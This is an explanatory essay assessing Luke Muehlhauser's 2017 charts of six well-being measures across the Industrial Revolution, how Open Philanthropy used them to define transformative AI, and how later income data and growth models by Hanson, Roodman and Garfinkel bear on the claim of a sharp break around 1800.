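# Luke Muehlhauser's "How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?" as a yardstick for transformative AI

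## What did the essay ask, and why?

Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a long essay he posted on his website in 2017, charts six measures of human well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. He concludes that no other change in recorded history comes close to the one that followed the Industrial Revolution, which began in eighteenth-century Britain. Muehlhauser worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had defined "transformative AI" by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. In 2019 it reused his chart to show how large a change it had in mind.

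Muehlhauser came to the subject as a generalist. In 2015 he joined Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) after serving as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. His official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting among the topics he investigated as a research analyst. He now leads the organisation's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy. He called the companion blog post of 12 September 2017 *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, and "amateur" is fair, because he mostly collected estimates that historians and economists had already made and put them on one page.

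### A funder in search of hits

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities on the strength of evidence that they work. According to GiveWell (2017), the project began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, a few months before the essay appeared. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who then ran Open Philanthropy, reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that its recommended grants rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016. About $11 million of the 2016 money went to work on potential risks from advanced AI. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, he put the figure for AI at roughly $40 million, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI. By 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), the organisation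 had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

With that much money and no fixed cause, the staff had to decide which problems to spend it on. Karnofsky set out their approach in *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 Open Philanthropy post. It relies on expected value, which is the good a grant would do if it succeeded multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is worth as much as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy resembles venture capital, in that a few enormous successes account for most of the good and make up for many failures. A funder who believes this will back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, provided the successes are big enough.

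Karnofsky's favourite case was the Green Revolution. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries without knowing whether it would work, and many people credit the resulting crops with saving over a billion people from starvation. Another was the contraceptive pill, whose crucial early research had a single funder, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick. Both cases were picked in hindsight, and Karnofsky conceded that survivorship bias was possible, since nobody has counted the failed bets. Muehlhauser also opens his essay with the Green Revolution, and says in a note that he took the summary from a talk by Karnofsky and did not examine the evidence for it. The example shows what Open Philanthropy was hoping for, but it is weak evidence about how often such hopes come true.

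Under this approach, a funder needs to know how much the largest possible developments would matter. Other things being equal, a development that would matter a hundred times as much as another deserves as much attention even if it is a hundredth as likely. Karnofsky therefore used a project's best plausible outcome as a stand-in for its importance. For changes in US policy, that meant outcomes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Some changes in history have been larger. In a June 2017 talk (transcript in GiveWell 2017), Karnofsky said that the Industrial Revolution had reduced poverty much more than any programme aimed at poverty, and asked whether there might be similar transitions ahead that a funder could influence, for better or worse.

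Muehlhauser expected a universal cure for cancer, for example, to be a huge benefit but to matter far less than AI systems that could automate most human labour, or than preventing a large-scale nuclear war. He added that the size of the impact is only one consideration, because an enormously important cause can also be hopeless or already have many other funders.

### Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI

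By then Open Philanthropy had applied this way of thinking to AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) proposed asking, for any cause, what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in that cause could compare. He thought the answer was no for most of the causes Open Philanthropy worked on, but saw a serious possibility that it was yes for AI. He called this possibility transformative AI, which he roughly defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

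He thought this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to get most of the credit for a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages.
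- Technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky used the word "unaided" in his description of AI scientists to distinguish them clearly from the AI systems that existed in 2016. He did not expect people to stop doing research, and he thought that humans and AI systems might well make faster progress together.

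Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. The description in terms of jobs shows the gap, because it covers what AI systems can do and at what price, but not their effects on people. Such systems could exist for some years before incomes or health changed much, and during those years AI would be transformative by the detailed definition but not yet by the rough one. The jobs description is also the only one of the three that includes a number. The descriptions of AI scientists and of AI-centred technology both rely on the phrase about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, so they are no more exact than the rough definition on the point Karnofsky wanted to clarify.

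Karnofsky wanted to measure AI by its effect on the world, and he left aside whether the systems would be conscious or have emotions. Three existing terms instead measured a machine against a human mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually meant a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Some researchers used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

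The choice affected what a funder would watch for. An AI system might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while remaining poor at many things people find easy. It would be neither an AGI nor a superintelligence, so a funder who watched only for those would miss it. Karnofsky gave two reasons for keeping such cases in view. Their benefits and risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still be well worth a funder's attention. Transformative AI could also arrive sooner if there are many routes to it and some do not require copying most of what a human brain does. Using the detailed definition, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. Coefficient Giving still used the term in 2026, when it wrote on the front page of *Project Tailwind*,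 a call for founders of AI safety projects, that the world is not ready for transformative AI.

Karnofsky wrote in his 2016 post that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had brought fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilisation, but he gave no figures. To judge whether some future with AI is "comparable", one has to know how much changed in those revolutions, and in what respects.

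### From investigation to personal project

Muehlhauser's essay partly supplies this for the Industrial Revolution. He says little about the agricultural revolution, which happened before written records and left hardly any usable data on well-being. In a note at the top, he explains that the essay began as one of his investigations for Open Philanthropy, but that he became fascinated and spent a good deal of his own time on parts of it. He thought vetting and editing it for Open Philanthropy's website would take more work than it was worth, so he and his colleagues agreed that he should post it himself. He asks readers to take the contents as his personal guesses and opinions, not as Open Philanthropy's position.

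The essay did not go through the checks that Open Philanthropy applied to its own publications. This matters more than it would for most blog posts because of how the organisation later used the chart. But Muehlhauser is unusually open about his working. He provides dozens of long notes, a public spreadsheet of the data, and an account of a measure he tried to construct and abandoned, the share of people living in slavery.

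Muehlhauser borrowed the word "transformative" from Karnofsky and broadened it to mean any change in human well-being about as large as the one that followed the Industrial Revolution, whatever its cause and whether it is good or bad. He admitted that the label was not ideal, since most people call much smaller things transformative, and invited suggestions for a better one. For simplicity, he considered only humans, though he wanted eventually to consider the future of other creatures whose welfare might matter.

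He asked four questions:

1. By how much did human well-being change between the centuries before the Industrial Revolution and the period after it?
2. Has recorded history seen other transitions of comparable size, in either direction?
3. How bad would a catastrophe have to be to cause a negative change that large?
4. What does all this suggest about developments still to come?

To compare the world before and after the Industrial Revolution, Muehlhauser first listed what seemed to him the key aspects of human well-being, such as health, income and political freedom. He looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE. He then charted the measures from that date until 2000 CE and inspected the charts to see how far the levels differed between the two periods.

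The procedure is simple, but its result depends heavily on which measures Muehlhauser could find. He had to leave out happiness and social ties, however much they matter, because nobody recorded them or could reconstruct them for the ancient world. In the last step, he looks for a break in the trend by eye, with some arithmetic but no statistical test. This is defensible if the break is as large as he says and the underlying estimates are sound.

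### Before and after what?

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to about 1760-1830. In those decades manufacturers mechanised spinning and weaving, ironmakers expanded their output, and steam engines began to replace muscle, wind and water. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, names four central inventions: the steam engine; the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once; the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine; and the coke blast furnace, which smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, instead of charcoal. All four used more coal and capital per unit of labour. To explain why this happened in Britain, Allen starts with the country's remarkably high wages and remarkably cheap energy. By about 1840 the new methods had spread to continental Europe and the United States.

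Economic historians consider the Industrial Revolution very important. Muehlhauser quotes Deirdre McCloskey, who called it the most important thing to happen to humanity since the domestication of plants and animals, and perhaps since the invention of language. He also quotes Gregory Clark, who says that growth in economic efficiency in successful economies rose from nearly zero to nearly 1% a year, and that real incomes in the most fortunate countries rose 10- to 15-fold over two centuries. The historians disagree about how sudden the change was, and Muehlhauser points out that they were not necessarily thinking of the measures he uses.

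Muehlhauser defines "before" the Industrial Revolution as 1000 BCE to 1760 and "after" as 1800 to 2000. He stopped at 2000 to make his sources easier to compare. He started "after" in 1800, although the revolution in Britain was not over until 1830, because he was interested in what he calls a trajectory change, a lasting bend in a long-run trend as opposed to a rise or fall that later events undo. Many of his global measures bend somewhere between 1800 and 1880, so starting in 1830 could have cut off the beginning of the change.

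The dates also show that most of the improvement in people's lives came decades after the machines. Muehlhauser offers two partial explanations: industry took time to spread beyond Britain and western Europe, and even where it had arrived, several decades usually passed before ordinary people were much better off. A "post-industrial era" that starts in 1800 therefore includes a long period when most of the world had no industry, so the label doesn't describe how people lived.

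The delay also bears on the question of cause. For convenience, Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the bends in his curves, which he takes to be the common view. He calls this assumption "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove", and in a note he says that he finds it plausible but is not sure he should call it probable. He also wonders in passing which collection of events the name "Industrial Revolution" refers to. He wanted to find the size of the change, which does not depend on its cause. If the growth of scientific knowledge, say, had separately produced both the factories and the longer lives, the curves would bend just as sharply.

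The comparison with AI is more open to objection, because Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI requires AI to cause a transition, whereas the essay measures a transition whose cause Muehlhauser only assumes. He recognised that understanding why the curves bent would help predict which future events could bend them again, but he did not examine this in the essay.

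## What did the six measures show, and how good are the data?

On all six of Muehlhauser's measures, the figures for 2000 are far above anything before 1800. The evidence for the earlier period is thin, and none of the six lines is a measured world series before that date. He assumed the early values for life expectancy, poverty and democracy. For energy capture and war-making capacity, he used one historian's estimates for the most advanced societies of each age. The income line comes from a calculation that starts with guesses about population.

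### Life expectancy, poverty and democracy

Historians seem to agree that average life expectancy at birth stayed between about 25 and 30 years until modern times, and Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line to represent this view. By 2000 the world average was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. That increase is more than seven times as large as the earlier variation, which he thinks may have been about five years.

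The studies behind the early line cover scattered places and periods. Skeletons from northern Egypt suggest a life expectancy of 21 years in the Neolithic period, and Chinese family records suggest 26 years for 1644-1739 and 32 for the century after. One historian puts late imperial China as high as the upper thirties or lower forties. Every regional estimate Muehlhauser found for the ancient and medieval world was below 45. Even if the world had averaged 45, far more than he thinks likely, people would still have gained about 21 years by 2000, so the rise in life expectancy is probably the safest of the six results. He expects that true data would show sharp drops during disasters such as the Black Death, so the smoothness of the early line is not meaningful.

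Estimates of extreme poverty, defined here as living on less than $1 a day after adjusting for prices, begin in 1820. For the 2,800 years before that, Muehlhauser again drew a gentle slope, because the researchers whose data he used believed that only a small elite had escaped such poverty. *CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*, a thread attacking the essay, objects that the underlying study goes back no further than 1820, which Muehlhauser acknowledges. The thread also calls money a poor way to compare living conditions across cultures and centuries. This objection has some merit for households that grew their own food and built their own homes, because statisticians have to assign dollar values to what those households produced for themselves.

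For democracy, Muehlhauser used Polity IV, a dataset that rates how democratic regimes are. Its ratings start in 1800, when 0.69% of people lived in a democracy, and he set every earlier year to zero. He admitted that this was somewhat inaccurate but was confident that earlier ratings would also have been close to zero. CarwilBJ replied that this treats all stateless societies, including the Iroquois, as undemocratic. That complaint about the definition is fair, but counting these societies as democratic would change the curve much only if they had held a sizeable share of the world's population, and neither writer gives a figure.

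### Energy and weapons

The figures for energy capture and war-making capacity come from a 2013 book by the historian Ian Morris. *Social Development* (Morris 2010), an earlier account of the same index, explains how he arrived at them. He wanted to compare East and West, so he estimated only the "core" of each, meaning its most developed societies at a given date. The Western core lay around Iraq, Egypt and Greece for most of antiquity, stretched to Italy under Rome, and moved north and west after 1400. By 2000 it was in North America. The Western curve therefore starts with people in the ancient Near East and ends with modern Americans. Muehlhauser guesses that average energy capture worldwide would rise somewhat less steeply.

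By these estimates, energy capture in the Western core was 20,000 kilocalories per person per day in 1000 BCE and 31,000 at the height of the Roman Empire. It fell to 25,000 by 700 CE, then reached 38,000 in 1800, 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000. Morris says that combining the evidence for earlier periods calls for "constant guesswork", but his guesses are constrained. He put 1700 at 32,000, for example, and thought this was probably off by less than 10%. He could not explain where eighteenth-century industry and transport got their extra energy if the figure was above 35,000, or how trade, industry and farming had grown so vigorously since 1400 if it was below 30,000. This kind of reasoning can't settle small differences, but it is good enough to distinguish 38,000 from 230,000.

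The war-making score combines the number of fighters a society can field with the range and force of their weapons, their speed and their supplies. The West in 2000 gets the maximum of 250 points, while no army before 1600 reaches 0.2. The West scores 0.5 in 1800 and 5 in 1900, though Morris calls the 1900 score "no more than a guesstimate", since 2.5 would be about as plausible. The 2000 score is so much larger than the older ones that halving them makes no visible difference.

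Muehlhauser writes that all his measures turn sharply upward shortly after 1800, but the West gained 98% of its war-making score after 1900. On a linear scale, the score barely rises during the nineteenth century. Its proportional growth did speed up earlier, from about fourfold over the three centuries before 1800 to tenfold between 1800 and 1900.

It is debatable whether the measures of energy and war-making belong in a study of well-being. Muehlhauser defends the war measure by arguing that military and civilian technology advance together, so a society that can bomb the far side of the world within hours can also send people and goods there. CarwilBJ calls the two measures "the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself", and adds that, according to anthropologists, the extra energy that came with farming went with worse lives. (The thread also mistakenly describes the war score as a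 unit of energy.) Morris warned that a high score for social development does not mean that people are happier. CarwilBJ's charge of circularity seems right for energy and weapons, which industry could hardly fail to increase, but it doesn't apply to life expectancy.

### How De Long estimated ancient incomes

Muehlhauser's figures for GDP per capita stay between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then rise to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. They match the "preferred" series in economist J. Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). That series relies on two strong assumptions.

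The first assumption allowed De Long to estimate incomes for periods without economic data. He compared the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world income from 1820 onwards with population growth. Until about the Second World War the two moved closely together, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long took this as a sign of the mechanism Thomas Malthus described, in which people who have more than they need to survive raise more children. If the same relationship held in earlier centuries, one can infer income from population growth. De Long did this with the economist Michael Kremer's population figures. The result is a backcast, an estimate made by applying a later relationship to an earlier period.

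The second is the new-goods adjustment. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices but makes no allowance for everything people could not buy at any price. De Long wrote that he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could buy only things made before 1800. As best he could tell, about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then. In some models of growth, true output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. De Long therefore assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, that new goods had multiplied output per person by a further four since 1800. He also published the series without this adjustment:

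| Year | Preferred series (1990 international dollars) | Without the new-goods adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 133 | 494 |
| 1300 | 89 | 331 |
| 1700 | 164 | 607 |
| 1750 | 178 | 662 |
| 1800 | 195 | 722 |
| 1850 | 300 | 788 |
| 1900 | 679 | 1,263 |
| 1950 | 1,622 | 2,138 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 6,103 |

Between 1800 and 2000, income grew about 33-fold in the preferred series and about 8.5-fold in the other. Muehlhauser charted the series with the larger increase, and his main text does not mention the adjustment.

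The adjustment also moves the bend in the income curve from about 1850 to about 1800. Without it, income grows by about 9% in each half-century from 1700 to 1850, and then by 60% between 1850 and 1900. With it, income already grows by 54% between 1800 and 1850. So the sharp turn at 1800 in the essay's income chart is mostly the effect of De Long's fourfold multiplier starting to apply.

The preferred figures are also easy to misread as ordinary purchasing power, but they are marked down for the lack of modern goods. Bolt and van Zanden, economic historians who have updated Maddison's work, cite a subsistence income of $350 to $400 a year at 1990 prices, and point out that a country can't stay below subsistence for long, because people would die. The world average in the preferred series is below that level until after 1850, so its early figures can't be ordinary purchasing power. Even the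 unadjusted series dips to $331 in 1300, which suggests that the backcast is at least slightly wrong.

### Did incomes really fall between 1000 and 1300?

When Muehlhauser looked closely at the years before 1800, he found that income "actually fluctuated a fair bit". The most striking change was a fall of a third between 1000 and 1300. He said in his companion blog post that this fall probably felt pretty awful to the people living through it, if the figures were roughly accurate.

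De Long inferred this fall from population figures, not from observed wages, prices or harvests. In those figures, the world's population grew from 265 million in 1000 to 360 million in 1200, then did not grow again until after 1300. His method converts slower population growth into lower income at $1,165 per percentage point, so the $163 drop in the unadjusted series corresponds to a fall of about 0.14 percentage points in the annual growth rate. De Long also gives a series with no fall, based on Maddison's assumption that income was constant before 1500. In Morris's estimates, which Muehlhauser charts alongside De Long's, energy capture in the Western core rises slightly over the same three centuries.

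The population data can't support such fine distinctions. De Long noted that the available estimates mostly agree, but that this did not make them correct. Toby Newberry's survey of the long-run datasets, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, explains that they agree because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers, some of which are now 40 to 100 years old. Kremer relied mainly on a 1978 atlas whose authors joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. The compilers of HYDE, the population dataset that Newberry considers best, give an uncertainty of 25% for 1700, 50% for 850 and 75% for the year 1. Errors of that size could easily create or hide a slowdown of 0.14 percentage points in annual growth, which changes population by only about 15% over a century.

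### Newer estimates of income

Newberry prefers De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment. He argues that the factor of four is openly arbitrary, so it is more honest to leave it out and mention the omission. He also finds De Long's thought experiment misleading, because someone who grew up around 1800 would not miss things they had never known. This second argument is about satisfaction, so someone who only wanted to measure production could reject it. But Muehlhauser was using GDP as a stand-in for well-being, so the argument counts against his choice of series.

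More recent work also fits the lower figure. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that world GDP per capita rose 8.4-fold between 1820 and 2000, from $1,174 to $9,915 at 2011 prices. That is almost the same as De Long's increase without the adjustment, but both estimates build on Maddison, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The timing is also similar. Average income rose by only 4% between 1820 and 1850, and growth picked up after that. Bolt and van Zanden treat 1820 as the first year for which incomes can be estimated in all the major regions, and they grade that year's data as moderate or low in quality everywhere.

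Estimates for earlier centuries cover some countries, and they show more change than a flat world line does. Income per person around the North Sea tripled between 1347 and 1820, while China, India and the Middle East stagnated or declined. In China it fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. Muehlhauser calls pre-industrial gains and losses minuscule next to what came later, which is too strong for the richest part of Europe. Still, the tripling took almost five centuries, an average of about 0.2% a year. British income per person then rose nearly tenfold in the 180 years to 2000, or about 1.3% a year.

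No one seems to have replaced the old world figures for the years before 1820. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward and Maddison Project growth rates back to 1820. For earlier years it uses Maddison's own final database, from 2010, and covers only the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700. The July 2026 update of Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* still uses that database for the years before 1820. The essay's main finding about income still holds in the newer research, but the gain is about a quarter of what Muehlhauser charted, and the upturn comes closer to 1850 than 1800.

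### Six lines on one chart

Muehlhauser's best-known chart plots all six measures together, each on its own vertical axis. He had little choice, because the measures have no common unit. But separate axes let each line rise to about the same height, which makes very different changes look alike. Between 1800 and 2000, life expectancy roughly doubled, Western energy capture rose sixfold, and the Western war-making score rose 500-fold.

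Muehlhauser was struck by how closely the lines track each other. He thought they might well have risen and fallen independently, as income did before 1800, yet they all show a single bend. But the early lines for life expectancy, poverty and democracy could not have risen and fallen, because he drew them flat or gently sloping. The energy and war-making lines come from the same historian, who regarded military power as largely a product of energy capture. The agreement among the six measures after 1800 is real evidence of a broad change, but before 1800 it is mostly a result of how he made the chart.

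*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a blog reply to the essay, pointed out that linear vertical axes can also mislead. On them, anything that grows at a constant percentage rate looks flat for centuries and then seems to explode, at a date that depends on the scale. The reply also raised the concern that errors grow larger further back in time and could conceal real growth.

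A logarithmic axis deals with the first worry. Equal distances on it represent equal percentage changes, so steady growth makes a straight line and only a change in the growth rate bends it. Four days after publishing his companion post, Muehlhauser added a note saying that the sharp jump around 1800-1870 was still there on a log scale, with a chart from a reader, Johannes Dahlström. The growth rates support this. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, income grew by less than 0.05% a year from 1000 to 1800 and by just over 1% a year from 1800 to 2000. Growth in Western energy capture rose from about 0.02% a year before 1800 to 0.9% after. (The democracy line can't be tested this way, because zero can't be plotted on a log scale.) A log scale doesn't correct errors in the old data, but they would have to be enormous to remove a change of this size. Whether growth broke suddenly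 or had been speeding up all along is a separate dispute.

### Happiness, social ties and slavery

The first "speculation" in Muehlhauser's companion post is that people lived badly by today's standards before the Industrial Revolution, and that most of what they care about improved enormously within a century or two of it. This can't be confirmed from his charts for happiness or for social ties such as trust and friendship, because he had to leave out those two aspects of well-being.

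Muehlhauser did not assume that a happiness curve would look like the others. People today who live in conditions like those before the Industrial Revolution tend to report much lower well-being than most. But people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs. He thought it was hard to say which mattered more. In the companion post, he called happiness arguably the most important aspect of well-being and doubted that it had improved as dramatically as the other aspects.

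Muehlhauser tried to chart slavery because he thought the share of people not enslaved might be a better measure of political freedom than democracy. He planned to collect every scholarly estimate of the enslaved share in any region and period, and combine these with population figures. He would fill gaps with estimates from the most similar time and place, then show the result to specialists. He gathered many estimates but ran out of time well before finishing.

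Muehlhauser changed his mind more than once as he read about slavery. A chart of the dates when states abolished it looked much like his other curves, with slow progress until about 1775 and a rapid rise afterwards. But abolition laws are a poor guide to how many people were enslaved. Slavery had largely died out in northern Europe during the Middle Ages, which suggested that the turning point came long before industry. He then learned that slavery had flourished in the Islamic world over the same centuries, and that many medieval serfs were perhaps not much freer than slaves. In Africa slavery was still expanding in the late nineteenth century, and historians estimate that between a fifth and a half of the population was enslaved in many areas. Most abolition outside Britain and the United States came under pressure from Britain and later from other European powers, which again suggested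 a turning point after 1800.

His second speculation builds on this reading. He suspected that if all the data existed, a factor analysis (a statistical method that looks for a few underlying influences behind many measures) would trace most of the variation in human well-being to productivity, and much of the rest to political freedom. He did not run one. His charts give little reason to treat freedom as a separate influence, since democracy rises along with everything else. He proposed freedom as a separate factor because he guessed that slavery, if he could chart it, might not follow the other measures until about 1900. He also gave perhaps the biggest reason to doubt the idea, which is that happiness and community might turn out to be major factors too if there were data on them.

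## Has anything else in history been comparable?

Muehlhauser thinks not. He added major historical events to his chart of the six measures and concluded that no other transition in recorded history, good or bad, was remotely similar in size. In his companion post, Muehlhauser complained about the history books he had read at school. They went on at length about the wheel, writing, money, the end of the western Roman Empire, the Black Death, the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution. He thought each of those chapters could have ended by admitting that people worldwide were still about as well off as they had been for millennia. (Four days later he added that there had been important progress before industry.)

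Three of the early lines on Muehlhauser's chart are assumptions, but the claim doesn't depend on them. Around 1800, most people were still very poor and could expect to live about 30 years, so no earlier event can have brought a lasting gain nearly as large as the one that followed. Earlier losses look small too. When Rome fell, energy capture in the West dropped by about a fifth on Morris's estimates, whereas it rose sixfold after 1800. Muehlhauser suspects that the historians who describe a real decline are right, but he cites evidence that the empire had never given its subjects noticeably longer lives or better health.

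The comparison is less fair to events whose effects came slowly. If the Scientific Revolution helped cause the Industrial Revolution, it deserves some credit for the later bend in the curves, even though the curves barely moved during the Scientific Revolution itself. Some historians make a similar case for the Black Death, which may have led to the Renaissance, then the Scientific Revolution, and finally the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser considers this possible but calls it a very long chain of speculation.

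Muehlhauser names the agricultural revolution as perhaps the best contender, but leaves it out because it predates written records and data on well-being are so limited. In De Long's series, which does go back that far, the world's population grows from 4 million to 50 million between 10,000 and 1000 BCE, while income per person, without the adjustment for new goods, rises only from $344 to $471. If these estimates are even roughly right, farming mostly increased population rather than income per person. Whether its effect was comparable to that of industry therefore depends on whether one measures population or how well each person lived.

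A disaster that prevented an imminent take-off could also have changed history as much as industry later did, yet it would have left the chart's curves flat. Muehlhauser concedes this is possible but doubts it happened. Historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, but they seem to agree that it needed several conditions at once, and a disaster could only have prevented a take-off if all of them were already in place. In the Greco-Roman world, Archimedes practised something like modern science, Heron invented a working steam engine, and an unknown inventor built a geared astronomical computer. No industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing.

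This makes a prevented take-off unlikely in any particular century, but the claim is weaker for history as a whole because nobody has a complete list of the conditions. Muehlhauser says he is not strongly confident in this view.

### A single break or a long acceleration?

The size of the change during the Industrial Revolution doesn't prove that there was a break from earlier growth, because a process that had been accelerating for thousands of years would also end in a huge rise. According to *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, commenters who did the calculations found that growth had been faster than exponential. This finding doesn't settle whether industry changed the pattern of growth or continued an old acceleration.

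One way to look into this is to work out how long the world economy took to double in each period. At a constant percentage growth rate, the doubling time stays the same. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, total output rose from $946 billion in 1850 to $2,052 billion in 1900, or 2.17-fold. The doubling time is 50 years multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and divided by the logarithm of 2.17, which comes to about 45 years. The same calculation for other periods gives:

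| Period | Years to double, without the new-goods adjustment | Years to double, preferred series |
|---|---|---|
| 1500-1600 | 255 | 255 |
| 1600-1700 | 267 | 267 |
| 1700-1750 | 137 | 137 |
| 1750-1800 | 112 | 112 |
| 1800-1850 | 92 | 48 |
| 1850-1900 | 45 | 31 |
| 1900-1950 | 36 | 26 |
| 1950-2000 | 18 | 15 |

Without the new-goods adjustment, no single break stands out. Growth speeds up in every period after 1700, and the doubling time roughly halves after 1700, again after 1850 and again after 1950. The much clearer break at 1800 in the preferred series comes mostly from the adjustment.

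These figures measure total output, which grows when the population grows as well as when each person produces more. Muehlhauser's measures of well-being instead track how people live. Before 1800, most growth in output came from population growth, so the world economy could speed up for centuries while the average person gained very little. A long acceleration in total output is therefore compatible with a sudden upturn in income per person.

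Economists have modelled the history of total output in quite different ways. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described it as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. The change from farming to industry is so gradual in this version that industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 140-fold, so by this measure farming was as big a change as industry.

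Hanson used De Long's preferred series, replacing only the population figures from before 10,000 BCE. His results are therefore not independent evidence for the break in Muehlhauser's income chart, which comes from the same series. The new-goods adjustment also affects one of his checks. When Hanson fitted a simpler version of the model to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, very close to the 37-fold growth in his data. But without the adjustment, output grew only 19-fold. (His preferred version predicted 22-fold.)

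David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, instead modelled history as one continuous acceleration with random shocks. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power. A power of zero would mean constant exponential growth. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the underlying growth rate by a little under half. An economy that followed this rule exactly would become infinitely large at a finite date, and the median date in his model is 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could either surge or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

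Roodman's model fits total output well over 12,000 years. On a graph with suitably stretched axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small fluctuations. But in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account, Roodman (2020) also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was a break. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible futures from there. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and output was above the 90th percentile in both years. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

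The model does much worse on income per person, the series closest to Muehlhauser's concerns. When Roodman fitted it to average world income, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE. He says the fit is so steep because incomes began to accelerate so suddenly a few centuries ago. This is fairly good evidence that the essay is right that living standards turned sharply upward, even if total output had been accelerating for much longer.

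Roodman's simulations also make it easier to imagine that an earlier take-off was prevented. They all start from the same economy in 10,000 BCE, yet growth explodes by 3000 BCE in one and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. If chance matters that much, a plague or a drought could have delayed industry for a very long time without showing up in Muehlhauser's curves.

### How far can the old data settle it?

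Roodman avoided De Long's income estimates where he could. He doubted that a relationship from the nineteenth century, when the world was escaping Malthusian limits, applied to earlier centuries, when those limits still held. He also found that De Long had filled in the figures for 1800 and 1850, so the exact timing of the changes in the table above means little. He did not use the new-goods adjustment either, because goods had also become better and more varied between 800 and 1800. When he reran the model on De Long's series as a check, it still showed acceleration.

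But both series rely on much the same guesses about ancient population. As far as Garfinkel (2020) could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the widely used figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in an old book. He also fitted a growth equation to the population figures up to 1700 and estimated an exponent between about -0.2 and 0.5, compared with Roodman's 0.55 for output. So even if the figures are reliable, they don't rule out a constant growth rate before industrialization. Garfinkel concluded that a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

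Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted in the comments that the data from year 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but he didn't think this favoured a one-off transition. He argued that throwing out bad data removes evidence on both sides, and that a continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis. He added that it also fits the better data from after 1500, which Hanson's separate modes fit terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition could easily have taken a few centuries, so growth after 1500 would look much the same on either view. He also pointed out that potatoes and maize from the Americas had fed a surge in population that might never have happened otherwise. He thought that industrial economies differ in kind from farming economies, which ran on plants and muscle, educated almost nobody and did hardly any organised research.

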